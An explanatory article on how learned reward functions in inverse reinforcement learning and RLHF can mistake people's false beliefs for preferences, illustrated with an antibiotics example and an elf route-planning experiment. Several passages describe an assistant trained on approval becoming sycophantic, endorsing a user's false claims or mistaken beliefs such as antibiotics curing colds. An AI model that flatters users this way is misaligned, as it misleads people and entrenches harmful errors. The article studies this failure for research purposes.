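# How learned reward functions can reinforce people's false beliefs

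## How a machine learns a reward from people, and where their beliefs enter

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program works out a scoring rule from what people do, choose or approve. Developers then train an AI system to score as highly as it can under that rule. This method shapes much of how chat assistants, and some route planners and robots, behave. The scoring rule, called the *learned reward*, stands in for the *true reward*, which scores outcomes by what a person wants and which nobody observes directly.

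People act and judge based on their beliefs, some of which are false. A method that learns a reward from behaviour without accounting for this can mistake a factual error for a preference, and a system trained on that reward may then confirm the error.

### States, actions and rewards

Reward learning uses terms from reinforcement learning, the training of programs by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates them with a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. The *state* is the current situation, here the room's temperature. The *actions* are turning the heater on and turning it off. The *dynamics* are how the world responds to actions. Here, the room warms with the heater on and cools with it off, at a speed the thermostat can't change. The *reward* is a number for each moment, here 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target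 and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, such as "heater on below 70°F". Training starts with a more or less random policy and adjusts it to get more reward.

A cold room with the heater running earns nothing yet, but warmth is on its way. The *value function* measures this: it gives the total future reward to expect from a state, usually with later rewards counting for a little less. An agent that plans ahead compares actions by their immediate reward plus the value of what comes next. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences, give the standard formula, which in slightly different letters is

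Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ follows, V is the value function, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The sum runs over all possible next states. The value of an action, Q, therefore depends on both what the agent wants (r) and how actions change the state (p). When the agent is a person, p is the person's belief about those changes, which can be wrong.

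### From behaviour and comparisons to a reward

Nobody has a good formula for the reward for scrambling an egg, though one is easy to write down for a thermostat or for chess. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) reversed the usual problem of finding the best behaviour for a given reward. Their method, *inverse reinforcement learning*, starts with behaviour that is already optimal and finds the reward function it maximises. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The function captured how travellers weigh traffic against distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the routes it recommended were 16–24% better on the developers' measure of quality.

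*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses people's judgements instead of demonstrations. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of short clips of a program playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot, and asked which clip was better. Feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions was enough to train it, and a person could teach it a complex new behaviour in about an hour.

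For language models, Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect people's choices between pairs of answers and fit a reward model to those choices. In an example from *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a student asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment, and a polite explanation is preferred to "just say you were busy". Last, developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. A lighter penalty means more *optimisation pressure*, a stronger push towards high learned reward. Current training also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. RLHF covers tasks without checkable answers, where the rater's own beliefs can influence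 the choice most.

The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point gives the higher-scored option a 73% chance, and a lead of two gives it 88%. Fitting uses the same formula to work back from choices to scores. If 88 raters in 100 choose A, the best-fitting scores put A two points ahead. Only the difference between scores matters, since adding a constant to every score changes no prediction. Zeng and colleagues derive this formula, known as Bradley-Terry, by assuming that a rater perceives each option's true worth plus a random error, and that the errors are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel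 distribution.

### The noisily rational person

Every such method needs a *human model*, an assumption about how a person's wants and beliefs produce behaviour. Bradley-Terry is the two-option case of the commonest one, Boltzmann rationality. In the form that Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use, the probability of choosing option c from a set C is

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)), summed over every option c′ in C

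β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and when β is large the person almost never errs. For choices that play out over time, Q replaces r.

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls Boltzmann rationality the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning, and Jeon and colleagues show that it applies to many kinds of human behavior. A demonstration is a choice among all the paths a person could have taken, and switching a robot off is a choice not to let it continue. Even shoes lined up at a door are evidence of the reward, because somebody preferred them that way. The robot uses each observation to update its estimate of the reward by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence.

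The human model can be wrong for reasons unrelated to beliefs. It requires the odds between two options to stay the same whatever other options are available, and Pitis points out that this fails when options are similar. If someone is indifferent between a pill and a nap, and a second brand of the same pill is added, the formula lowers the probability that they choose the nap from a half to a third, even though their preferences haven't changed. Such a mismatch between the model and how people really choose is called a *misspecification*, and false beliefs produce a different one.

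### A patient with a cold

An invented example will serve throughout. A patient has a cold and wants to recover. She wrongly believes that antibiotics cure colds.

The patient is made up, but her mistake is common. Antibiotics act on bacteria, not on the viruses that cause colds. In the placebo-controlled trials covered by *Herbal Medicine in Acute and Chronic Sinusitis; Still a Cinderella?*, antibiotics did not improve recovery from a cold, and adults who took them had about 2.6 times the risk of side effects. Yet only 42.1% of people know that antibiotics do not work on viral infections, according to a review of 227 studies from 98 countries described in ContagionLive's *Public Education Strategies Could Aid Antibiotic Stewardship* (2025).

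In this example, being well by Friday is worth 10 points to the patient, and taking the tablets subtracts 1 point for the money and the upset stomachs. Her real chance of being well by Friday is 60% with or without the tablets, but she believes they raise it to 90%.

| | Tablets | Rest only | Chance she chooses tablets (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On her belief | 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 88% |
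| On the facts | 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 27% |

Her goal is the same in both rows. Changing only the forecast shifts her from usually resting to nearly always taking the tablets.

### The assumption of a shared picture

Standard methods ignore that difference and assume that the person and the learning program use the same dynamics. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, observe that most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms treat the user's internal picture of the world as accurate. Economists make the same assumption, called *rational expectations*, that people's subjective probabilities match the actual ones. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption, but it is convenient because an analyst can then estimate the probabilities from data and has only the reward left to find. Without it, the problem has three parts, which Herman, Gindele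 and colleagues (2016) list in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*: the person's reward, the person's beliefs about the dynamics, and the real dynamics.

Suppose a method that makes the assumption is applied to the patient's choices, and it is given that recovery is worth 10 points and has a 60% chance with or without the tablets. Recovery then adds 6 points to both options, so it can't explain her preference. She still takes the tablets 88% of the time, which under the formula requires a two-point lead, and the method can only attribute that lead to the tablets themselves. The learned reward therefore assigns +2 to taking antibiotics, as if she liked it, when the true value is −1. The 3-point error equals the amount her false belief added to the value she expected from the tablets, 10 × (0.9 − 0.6).

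A designer could prevent this by making reward depend only on recovery. The two options would then have equal reward, so the model would predict that she chooses each half the time and would have to treat her steady preference for tablets as chance. Shaheen, West and Zhang describe both outcomes in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, where behaviour that comes from a misconception is interpreted either as desired or as noise. In their example, people avoid a safe shortcut because they believe it is dangerous, and the program concludes that they like long walks.

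RLHF for language models makes the assumption harder to see. Lambert notes that its standard form has no dynamics, because each episode is a single prompt and answer. Suppose the patient prefers an answer that suggests antibiotics to one that suggests rest because of what she expects to happen afterwards. The reward model doesn't represent that expectation separately, so it becomes part of the score. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the learned function as a surrogate, tacitly assumed to favour the same policy as the true reward. Her ratings make the two favour different policies. Hiring more raters helps with random mistakes, which average out, but not with an error that most raters share, and fewer than half of people hold the correct belief here.

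Shaheen and colleagues tested whether feedback shifts with belief. Their 211 participants helped plan a cartoon elf's route to a cookie across a grid with holes. The goal stayed fixed, but participants were randomly assigned to read either that the ground was stable or that it was slippery near the edges. They never saw the elf move, so nothing could correct their belief. They then gave feedback in three ways: choosing between two routes, dragging a route into a better shape, and placing obstacles to make the elf replan. Those who had read the warning steered the elf further from the edges, and their ratings of the risk of slipping statistically accounted for part of the shift. The researchers found no sign that the effect depended on the type of feedback, so swapping comparisons for corrections would not remove it.

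The experiment used a simple setting and blunt instructions, and almost all the participants came from one university. It randomised the instructions rather than the beliefs, so the evidence that the instructions changed the feedback is stronger than the evidence that they did so by changing beliefs. The experimenters also didn't train a system on the feedback. The claim that skewed feedback produces a skewed reward therefore rests on the arithmetic above and on simulations such as those of Reddy and colleagues, in which a standard algorithm failed to recover the right reward from users with mistaken beliefs but succeeded once it had an estimate of those beliefs.

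### What counts as a failure

Here, a learned reward fails when it departs from the person's *informed preference*, meaning what they would want if their mistake were corrected. That preference is harder to define when the want itself depends on the mistake. If the patient knew the facts, she would count the tablets as a loss of 1 point, but the learned reward for them is a gain of 2. Not every departure changes a decision. If she had believed that the tablets raised her chances only to 65%, the same calculation would have given a loss of half a point, which is still wrong but still favors rest.

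The definition doesn't require a complete scale of human values. It requires only that the person would choose differently on learning the fact, which is an ordinary thing to expect of a patient with a cold. Some would reject the definition because it relies on preferences. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces how RLHF inherited the premises that preferences exist and that all of them can be measured. It cites economists who think preferences are prohibitively hard to measure, and others who doubt that they exist.

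Misrepresenting someone's interest is a fault in the scoring function, whereas reinforcing their mistake means leaving them surer of something false than they would otherwise have been. Either can happen without the other. Suppose a pharmacy's stock software learns from purchases that the patient likes antibiotics, and orders more. It has her interest wrong, but she never hears of the order, so her belief doesn't change. Now suppose a diary assistant has correctly learned that she wants to get well with little bother, and clears her evenings so that she can sleep. She also takes some leftover antibiotics, recovers sooner because of the sleep, and credits the tablets. The researchers whose review ContagionLive reports think that people acquire the misconception partly this way, by taking antibiotics for illnesses that pass on their own. Better reward inference would not help here, because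 the reward is already right; the patient needs to be told that the tablets didn't cure her. A chat assistant that learns from her approval can do both kinds of harm, if she gives high ratings to answers that endorse antibiotics and it learns to give more of them.

People can be wrong about how the world works, as the patient is, or about what the AI did or can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar et al., 2025) reports a human study in which raters' beliefs about an agent's capabilities significantly affected which behaviour they preferred. People can also be wrong about a claim made in the conversation itself and reward the answer that agrees with them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces sycophancy, the endorsement of a user's view even when it is false, to this kind of bias in the ratings. Finally, people can be wrong about whether the thing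 they value exists, like someone who sends money every month to a sweetheart invented by a fraudster.

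## Mistakes about how the world works, read as preferences

A person who avoids a safe path because she thinks it is dangerous takes the same route as a person who dislikes the path. Suppose the learner, the program that infers the reward, has only the first person's route as data and assumes she knows the path is safe. It can then explain the route only by her tastes, so it gives the path a negative reward even though she doesn't dislike it. A system trained on that reward avoids the path on her behalf. The same kind of error turned a false hope into a liking in the antibiotics example.

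### A detour around safe ground

For example, in the elf game that Shaheen and colleagues designed, the elf loses 1 point for each step, gains 10 for reaching the cookie, and loses 100 for falling into a hole. The elf never slips on stable ground, but on slippery ground it has a one-in-three chance of sliding into a hole from any tile beside one.

Suppose the straight route on a small map takes six steps and crosses one tile beside a hole, while a detour takes ten steps and stays away from the hole. The ground is stable, but the player planning the route believes it is slippery. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table ignores discounting and counts all six steps even if the elf falls.

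| | Straight route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| On her belief | ⅔ × 10 − ⅓ × 100 − 6 ≈ −33 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| On the facts | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 10 = 0 |

She expects the risk of falling to take about 37 points off the straight route, so four extra steps seem worth taking. The learner's model correctly treats the ground as stable, so in that model her detour loses 4 points every time. The tile at the edge is the only thing about the straight route that could put her off, and any penalty above 4 points on that tile explains her choice on this map.

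Larger maps narrow the learner's estimate. The player expects crossing the tile to lose her a third of 110 points (the fall plus the lost cookie), or about 37, so she will accept up to 36 extra steps to avoid it. A learner that sees her on enough maps will therefore settle on a penalty of about 37 points, although the true penalty is zero, apart from the points lost on any step.

The agent then applies this penalty on new maps. If the way round is 20 steps longer, the agent still takes it, which loses the player twice as many points as the cookie is worth and protects her from nothing. If the only route runs along an edge and the agent is free to stay at home, it doesn't fetch the cookie. The penalty does damage even on real ice, because the agent counts 37 points for the real chance of slipping and another 37 for the player's supposed dislike. It therefore accepts detours of up to 73 steps,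 when she would accept at most 36.

The opposite mistake can be more dangerous. Suppose the ground is slippery but the player thinks it is stable, so she sends the elf straight along the edge. If the learner's model includes the ice and assumes that she knows about it too, the learner will infer that she hardly minds a fall. At those odds, the straight route is worth taking only if the penalty for falling into a hole is at most 2 points, but the true penalty is 100.

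*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports simulations of this kind of overconfidence. In the simulated environments, 30% of moves went in an unintended direction, but the demonstrators believed the chance was smaller. The error in the learned reward was more closely related to how far their behaviour departed from what the learner expected than to the size of their mistake about the dynamics. The elf map shows how such a mistake can leave behaviour unchanged. A player who puts the chance of slipping at 3% expects to lose 3.3 points at the edge and still goes straight, so her mistake does no harm there, but at 4% she expects to lose 4.4 points and takes the detour.

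Mathematical results are less reassuring than the simulations. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers three standard human models: perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality, and maximum causal entropy, which is related to Boltzmann rationality. None of them is robust to even slight misspecification of the dynamics, so a designer can't assume that a small false belief will have a small effect. This is consistent with the simulations, because they describe only a few environments and a guarantee has to hold in all of them.

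### The elf experiment in detail

The example assumes that people's feedback changes with their beliefs about the ground. Shaheen and colleagues tested this with their 211 participants in two stages. The first was meant to give everyone initial beliefs about the ground, and the second to change those beliefs.

In the first stage, participants saw two versions of the elf's world, one with dry grass and one with ice and snow, and the researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of them. Participants rated the chance of slipping, from 1 to 5, on a plan that ran along the cliff edge and on one that stayed well away from it. They also drew their own route. The researchers used these answers to measure how each person saw the risk and how cautiously they planned before receiving any instructions.

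In the second stage, participants saw the words "We have received more information!", followed by either the reassuring text about stable ground or the warning about slippery edges. Both texts described the ground without recommending a route, because the researchers wanted to discourage people from simply following instructions. Participants then rated the risk again and played the comparison, correction and obstacle games in random order, with five scored rounds of each.

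To score the feedback, the researchers solved each of the 20 maps twice, once for stable ground and once for slippery ground. A participant's score rose as their routes got closer to the slippery solution and further from the stable one. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much participants differed from one another. Negative numbers mean the reassuring text reduced perceived risk or caution.

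| | Grass | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring text → rated risk | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Rated risk → cautious feedback | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Indirect effect of the text, through rated risk | −0.593 | −0.327 |
| 95% interval for the indirect effect | −0.920 to −0.292 | −0.547 to −0.149 |
| Remaining direct effect of the text | −0.475 | −0.662 |

The indirect effect is the product of the two rows above. On grass, the reassuring text lowered people's estimate of the risk, which moved their routes about 0.6 standard deviations towards those suited to stable ground. Neither interval includes zero. The indirect effect looks larger on grass than on ice, but the interval for the difference runs from −0.641 to 0.102, so there is no good evidence that the scenery mattered. With only about a hundred people per scene, the trial could have missed a moderate difference.

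Participants' risk ratings account for a little over half of the text's total effect on feedback for grass and a third for ice, so the researchers call the mediation partial. A single five-point question is a crude measure of a belief, so some of the remaining effect may come from beliefs the question didn't capture. Some participants may also have planned the route they thought the text called for. Nervous people might both rate the risk higher and steer wider, which would inflate the second row of the table, although the researchers could partly adjust for this using the baseline answers.

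The participants had an average age of 20, and 81% were undergraduates. The maps were grids of 6 by 12 tiles. Nobody saw the elf walk, so the trial didn't test whether watching her cross an edge safely would have corrected a false belief. Shaheen and colleagues doubt that watching would always be enough, since beliefs often survive contrary evidence and a cautious user may stop the agent before it tries the edge.

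The trial trained no reward model, so the evidence that skewed feedback leads to a skewed reward still comes from work such as the simulation by Reddy and colleagues. They tested each inferred reward by training a policy on it and measuring how much true reward the policy collected. Rewards inferred without accounting for the users' false beliefs did badly. According to Shaheen and colleagues, Gong and Zhang (2020), whose method infers beliefs and rewards together, found that ignoring a false belief can even produce the opposite of the real preference. Neither the trial nor the simulation follows a real person's mistake all the way to a trained system.

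### Good predictions from a wrong reward

Almost no check of the learner's predictions would show developers that the dislike of edges is invented. The learner correctly predicts every detour around a single edge tile. For two such tiles in a row, the player expects to lose 61 points, because the elf can fall only once, while the learner adds two penalties for a total of 73. Only a detour of between 61 and 73 extra steps would expose the difference, and a grid of 72 tiles with a dozen or more holes has no room for one.

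In *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2018 post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Steinhardt and Evans describe the same difficulty in plans that unfold over time. Someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A learner that understands the plan could be right every day, but a few small errors about how the plan works would drop it below 99%. Choosing the more accurate learner would then favour the wrong account of what the person wants.

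Their post sorts such errors by what the learner gets wrong about the person, such as which actions are available to her. If the learner assumes she can do something that she can't, it may infer that she strongly prefers not to do it. For instance, the elf can't move diagonally. A learner that assumed the elf could would observe players taking two steps round every corner, losing an extra point each time, and would infer that they dislike moving diagonally.

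A reward learner can also be wrong about what information a person has. Suppose someone walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes she knew the opening hours rules out that she wanted coffee and concludes that she wanted a walk. Similarly, when someone keeps forgetting his passwords and resetting them, the learner concludes that he likes resetting them.

Steinhardt and Evans also mention a person who takes a drug widely known not to work. He may believe that it works, he may have picked up the wrong pill, or he may take it for its side effects. The purchase record is the same in all three cases, but the help he needs is different. If he is mistaken about the drug, he needs the facts. If he mixed up the pills, he needs the right box. If he wants the side effects, he may need no help at all.

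Steinhardt and Evans point out that a plan may also look irrational because the person knows something missing from the learner's model. For example, a resident who avoids a footbridge may know that it floods. If the learner assumes its map is correct and attributes every departure from it to a false belief, it will direct her to the bridge even when it is flooded. Allowing for false beliefs therefore helps only to the extent that the learner's model of the world is accurate.

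A learner can also treat behaviour that its model can't explain as noise. Steinhardt and Evans simulated this with an example of procrastination rather than false belief, in which Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a model that allowed only for rational choice plus random error assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finished it on the final day, the estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because the model now attributed the whole sequence to chance. A model that also allowed for procrastination never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

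### The puzzle that needs a hint

In all these cases the learner only observes the person, and letting the two interact might seem to help. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes such a setting as a game with two players, a human and a robot. Both are rewarded according to the human's reward function, but the robot doesn't know that function at the start, so it has a reason to learn what she wants while it helps her.

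The usual solution to the game is a pair of strategies that work best together, and the robot interprets the human's actions assuming that she follows hers. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning vs. Irrational Human Preferences*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a user called orthonormal, gives an example of how this can go wrong. LessWrong's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* page dates the post to 18 June 2016. In the example, a person wants to solve a hard mathematical puzzle but can't without a hint, which the robot could give, so she gives up. The robot's model of the world may include the fact that she can't solve the puzzle alone, but its rule for interpreting her behaviour assumes that she plays optimally, and an optimal player who wanted the solution would have found it. The robot therefore concludes that she doesn't want the puzzle solved, and if giving a hint has any downside,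 it never gives one.

Some invented numbers show how quickly this happens. Suppose the robot starts with a 50% chance that she wants the solution. The solution is worth 10 points to her if she wants it and nothing if she doesn't, and giving a hint subtracts 1 point. In the robot's model of people, someone who wants the solution has a 95% chance of finding it, and someone who doesn't want it has a 95% chance of giving up. When she gives up, Bayes' rule cuts the chance that she wants the solution to 5%. The expected value of a hint is now 0.05 × 10 − 1 = −0.5 points, so the robot doesn't give one. If she gives up on a second puzzle, the chance falls to 0.3%.

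If the robot had instead used its knowledge that she gives up without a hint regardless of what she wants, it would have kept the odds even after she gave up. A hint would then have been worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 points.

The person in this example is right that she can't solve the puzzle. The mistake is entirely in the robot's human model, as with the diagonal moves. But someone who wrongly thought the puzzle had no solution would also give up, and the robot would misread her in the same way. Shaheen and colleagues make a similar point about interactive systems in general. Repeated exchanges may bring the user's and the system's understanding of the world together, but if the user keeps avoiding a place out of unfounded fear and the system can't represent that fear, it may still interpret the avoidance as a preference.

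*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, describes a later version of the game by Shah and colleagues (2020), who consider it unrealistic to expect people always to play optimally. Their robot starts with an estimate of how the human would respond to each strategy it might adopt, and picks the best strategy given that estimate. If the estimate is that the human gives up unless she gets a hint, the robot would give her one. This approach depends on the estimate, and the survey lists making it robustly accurate as a challenge.

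Experiments with assistants for building tasks suggest how much this choice matters. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trained assistants with eight different models of a human builder and tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with rational or Boltzmann-rational builders performed worst. All the builders were simulated, and the comparison concerns rationality in general, not false beliefs specifically.

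### Telling false beliefs from chance, caution and taste

Unlike random error, a false belief about danger pushes a player's choices the same way every time. Under the Boltzmann formula, a player takes the worse of two routes at most half the time, even if she chooses at random, so the chance that she takes it ten times in a row is at most 1 in 1,024. Ten detours in a row in the elf game are therefore very unlikely to be noise, but they could come from either a false belief or a preference.

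*Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations in which a learner used the noisily rational model, which treats people's systematic irrationality as random noise. The results could be so poor that the learner would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial guess. When the learner instead had the right model of the irrationality, it learned more from irrational people than from rational ones.

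The elf game shows how that is possible. A learner can infer how much the frightened player minds a fall from her detours, but it can't infer this from the route of a well-informed player on stable ground, who walks along the edge whether the penalty for falling into a hole is 10 points or 1,000. If the learner knows that the frightened player puts the chance of slipping at one in three, and she accepts 36 extra steps but refuses 37, then she must mind a fall as much as losing between 98 and 101 points. However, the learner needs a precise model of her mistake to work this out.

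People allow for one another's mistakes when they infer preferences from choices. Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a program that could explain choices by false beliefs and by inconsistency over time, then asked human subjects to interpret the same choices. Like the program, the subjects explained some of the choices as systematic departures from the best course rather than as signs of what the person wanted.

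Real risk aversion is harder to separate from a false belief, because it also produces steady avoidance. A risk-averse person knows the odds but gives possible losses extra weight. That weighting is part of what she wants, so a learned reward should keep it. The two are easy to tell apart when there is no risk of slipping, because a risk-averse person who knows this has no reason to avoid the edge. But if the true chance of slipping is 1 in 100, crossing the edge loses 1.1 points on average, which most people would accept to save four steps. Someone who gives losses five times the usual weight counts this as 5.5 points and takes the detour, as does someone who wrongly believes the chance of slipping is one in three.

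Changing one thing at a time separates the explanations:

| Why she takes the detour | She learns that the chance is 1 in 100 | Someone covers the hole | She faces an unrelated bet with known odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief about the ice | Goes straight | Goes straight | Bets normally |
| Risk aversion | Still detours | Goes straight | Turns down bets that most people take |
| Dislike of edges | Still detours | Still detours | Bets normally |
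| Random error | Detours now and then | Detours now and then | Errs now and then |

The middle column can't distinguish a false belief from risk aversion, because covering the hole removes both the real danger and the imagined one. Telling her the true odds does distinguish them, and it also helps her somewhat if her belief was false.

An experimenter can also ask about the belief directly, as Shaheen and colleagues did with their 1-to-5 rating. *RENEW* (2026) describes a case where questions about preference and belief get different answers. A program plans a route through a maze using a faulty model in which it can pass through walls. A person may say the path through the wall is better because it reaches the goal sooner, but reject it when asked which path is possible. *RENEW* uses answers about what is possible to repair the program's model, which works when people are right about the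 world, as they nearly always are about walls. The program still needs another source for what is true, because the frightened player's answer is good evidence of what she believes but would teach it that stable ground is slippery.

Giving her the facts can also mislead the experimenter. If she is told that the ground is safe but doesn't believe it, she will keep taking the detour, and according to the table she will look like someone who dislikes edges. The experimenter therefore has to ask her to estimate the risk again after telling her. If her estimate has hardly changed, the detour is not yet evidence that she dislikes edges.

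## Whether beliefs and wants can be told apart from behaviour

Telling the player the true odds, covering the hole and offering her an unrelated bet all change her situation. A learner that can only observe her has to separate her beliefs from her wants using her choices alone. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this is impossible without assumptions about people that can't be learned by observing them.

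The proof models a person as two parts, a reward function R and a *planner* p. The planner covers everything that turns her wants into behaviour, including her foresight, her habits and any false beliefs. It takes a reward function and returns a policy. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the policy π that she follows if p(R) = π. The learner sees only π, which the proof generously assumes it already knows perfectly.

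### One choice, five explanations

Suppose the patient with a cold always takes the tablets instead of just resting. At least five pairs are compatible with that.

| How she chooses | What she wants | What a machine with this reward does |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the action with the higher reward | Tablets 1, rest 0 | Gives her tablets |
| Picks the action with the lower reward | Tablets −1, rest 0 | Keeps tablets from her |
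| Takes tablets whatever she wants | 0 for everything | Has no reason to do anything |
| Thinks tablets raise her chance of recovery from 60% to 90%, and picks what she expects to be better | Recovery 10, tablets −1 | Lets her rest |
| Thinks the same about tablets, and picks what she expects to be worse | Recovery −10, tablets 1 | Gives her tablets, and keeps her ill if it can |

The fourth row is the true one. In the fifth, she expects −8 points from the tablets and −6 from resting, and chooses the tablets even though she expects them to be worse. All five rows predict that she will take the tablets every time, so watching her through another hundred colds wouldn't favour any row over the others.

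Any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always returns the patient's actual policy. That pair is compatible with her behaviour, so her behaviour does not rule out any reward function.

If the learner knows that a person acts optimally, it can narrow down her possible rewards by watching her in enough different environments. This doesn't work if the learner doesn't know how she chooses her actions, because then she could do anything in the next environment.

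The machine also has no policy that guarantees low *regret*, which is the reward a policy loses compared with the best policy. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, giving the patient the wrong one of two treatments can lose her 2 points. Choosing by coin toss still loses her 1 point on average in the worst case, and no policy has a better worst case. Mindermann and Armstrong use an earlier theorem to show that, in general, for any policy the machine chooses, some reward function gives it at least half the largest possible regret.

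### Why the simplest explanation doesn't win

When several explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. A few goals and a few biases might seem a compact way to describe a person. If they are, choosing the simplest explanation would identify the person's true goals and biases.

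But the false explanations can be nearly as compact. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces the patient's behaviour does store her wants and her mistaken beliefs. With a few extra instructions, a programmer could use that program to compute her choice in every situation, call the result a fixed habit, and attach a reward of zero. A few different instructions would give the first row of the table, where she wants whatever she does, or the second, where she wants the opposite. These three *degenerate* pairs are therefore always among the simplest. The fourth row differs from the fifth by only two minus signs, one on the reward and one in the planner, so simplicity hardly distinguishes a person's wants from their exact reverse.

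The result depends on the programming language. The proof covers only languages in which the conversions above are short, and someone could design a language in which the true pair is the single symbol 0. The claim that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones is a conjecture. In its favour, Mindermann and Armstrong argue that a realistic planner has to record the size of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. If the conjecture is false, the true pair is about as complex as the degenerate ones, and we still can't use simplicity to choose between them.

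### A complete record of behaviour

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper on learning from human comparisons, reached a similar conclusion in an Alignment Forum post. In his "easy goal inference problem", a learner has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considers this problem wide open.

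Better predictions of the patient's behaviour eventually stop helping. A perfect model of her predicts that she takes the tablets, and a machine that imitates the model gives her tablets. To do better than she does, the machine has to identify which of her choices are mistakes, and predictive accuracy doesn't measure that. Christiano calls the error model, which describes such mistakes, "the main affair" and not "an afterthought".

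The complete table might show that the patient rests after reading a leaflet about viruses and antibiotics. The learner can infer that she had a false belief only by assuming that the leaflet informed her. It might instead have frightened her, or she might do whatever leaflets tell her. A leaflet full of false claims could also change her choice, and nothing in the table determines which choice to count as what she wants.

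Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks, where people are close to rational and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. He thinks goal inference can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

### Assumptions that break the tie

People often agree about what someone wants and where that person goes wrong, even though the impossibility result applies to people as well as machines. Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people share assumptions they didn't get from observing behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as approximately rational and which wants are likely.

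Two such assumptions narrow the table above to one row. If people usually pick what they expect to be better, we can rule out the second, third and fifth rows. If people want medicine for its effects, we can also rule out the first. Both assumptions seem safe for a patient with a cold, though the second would be wrong for someone who eats cough sweets for the taste.

Prior knowledge about a person can do similar work. In an example from de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Either he wants anchovies, or he wants tuna and has misread the can. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a formula for inferring goals and beliefs together, which in simplified form is

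P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(belief) × P(actions | goal, belief)

Suppose Ben takes a can of anchovies, and shoppers misread a can one time in ten. If the learner starts by assuming that he is equally likely to want tuna or anchovies, the chance that he wanted tuna is 10%. If it starts with a 2% chance that he wants anchovies, because he hates them, the chance that he wanted tuna is 84%. Ben did the same thing in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what the learner assumed beforehand.

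Given such assumptions, watching someone for longer can help. *MMToM-QA* (2024), a test of whether AI systems can infer people's mental states, includes scenarios in which people search a home for something. If someone walks past a cupboard and never goes back to check it, she probably doesn't think that what she wants is inside. If a particular object is in the cupboard, she is either wrong about where it is or looking for something else.

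Even the right kind of explanation leaves its numbers loose. Return to the patient who takes tablets 88% of the time, which implies that she expects them to leave her 2 points better off. If the learner knows that she counts the tablets themselves as a loss of 1 point, then

value of recovery × believed gain in the chance of recovery = 3

A patient who takes tablets might value recovery at 10 points and think the tablets add 30 percentage points to her chances, or value it at 30 points and think they add 10. She expects to gain 3 points in both cases, so a system learning her reward function from her behaviour needs another source of information to tell them apart.

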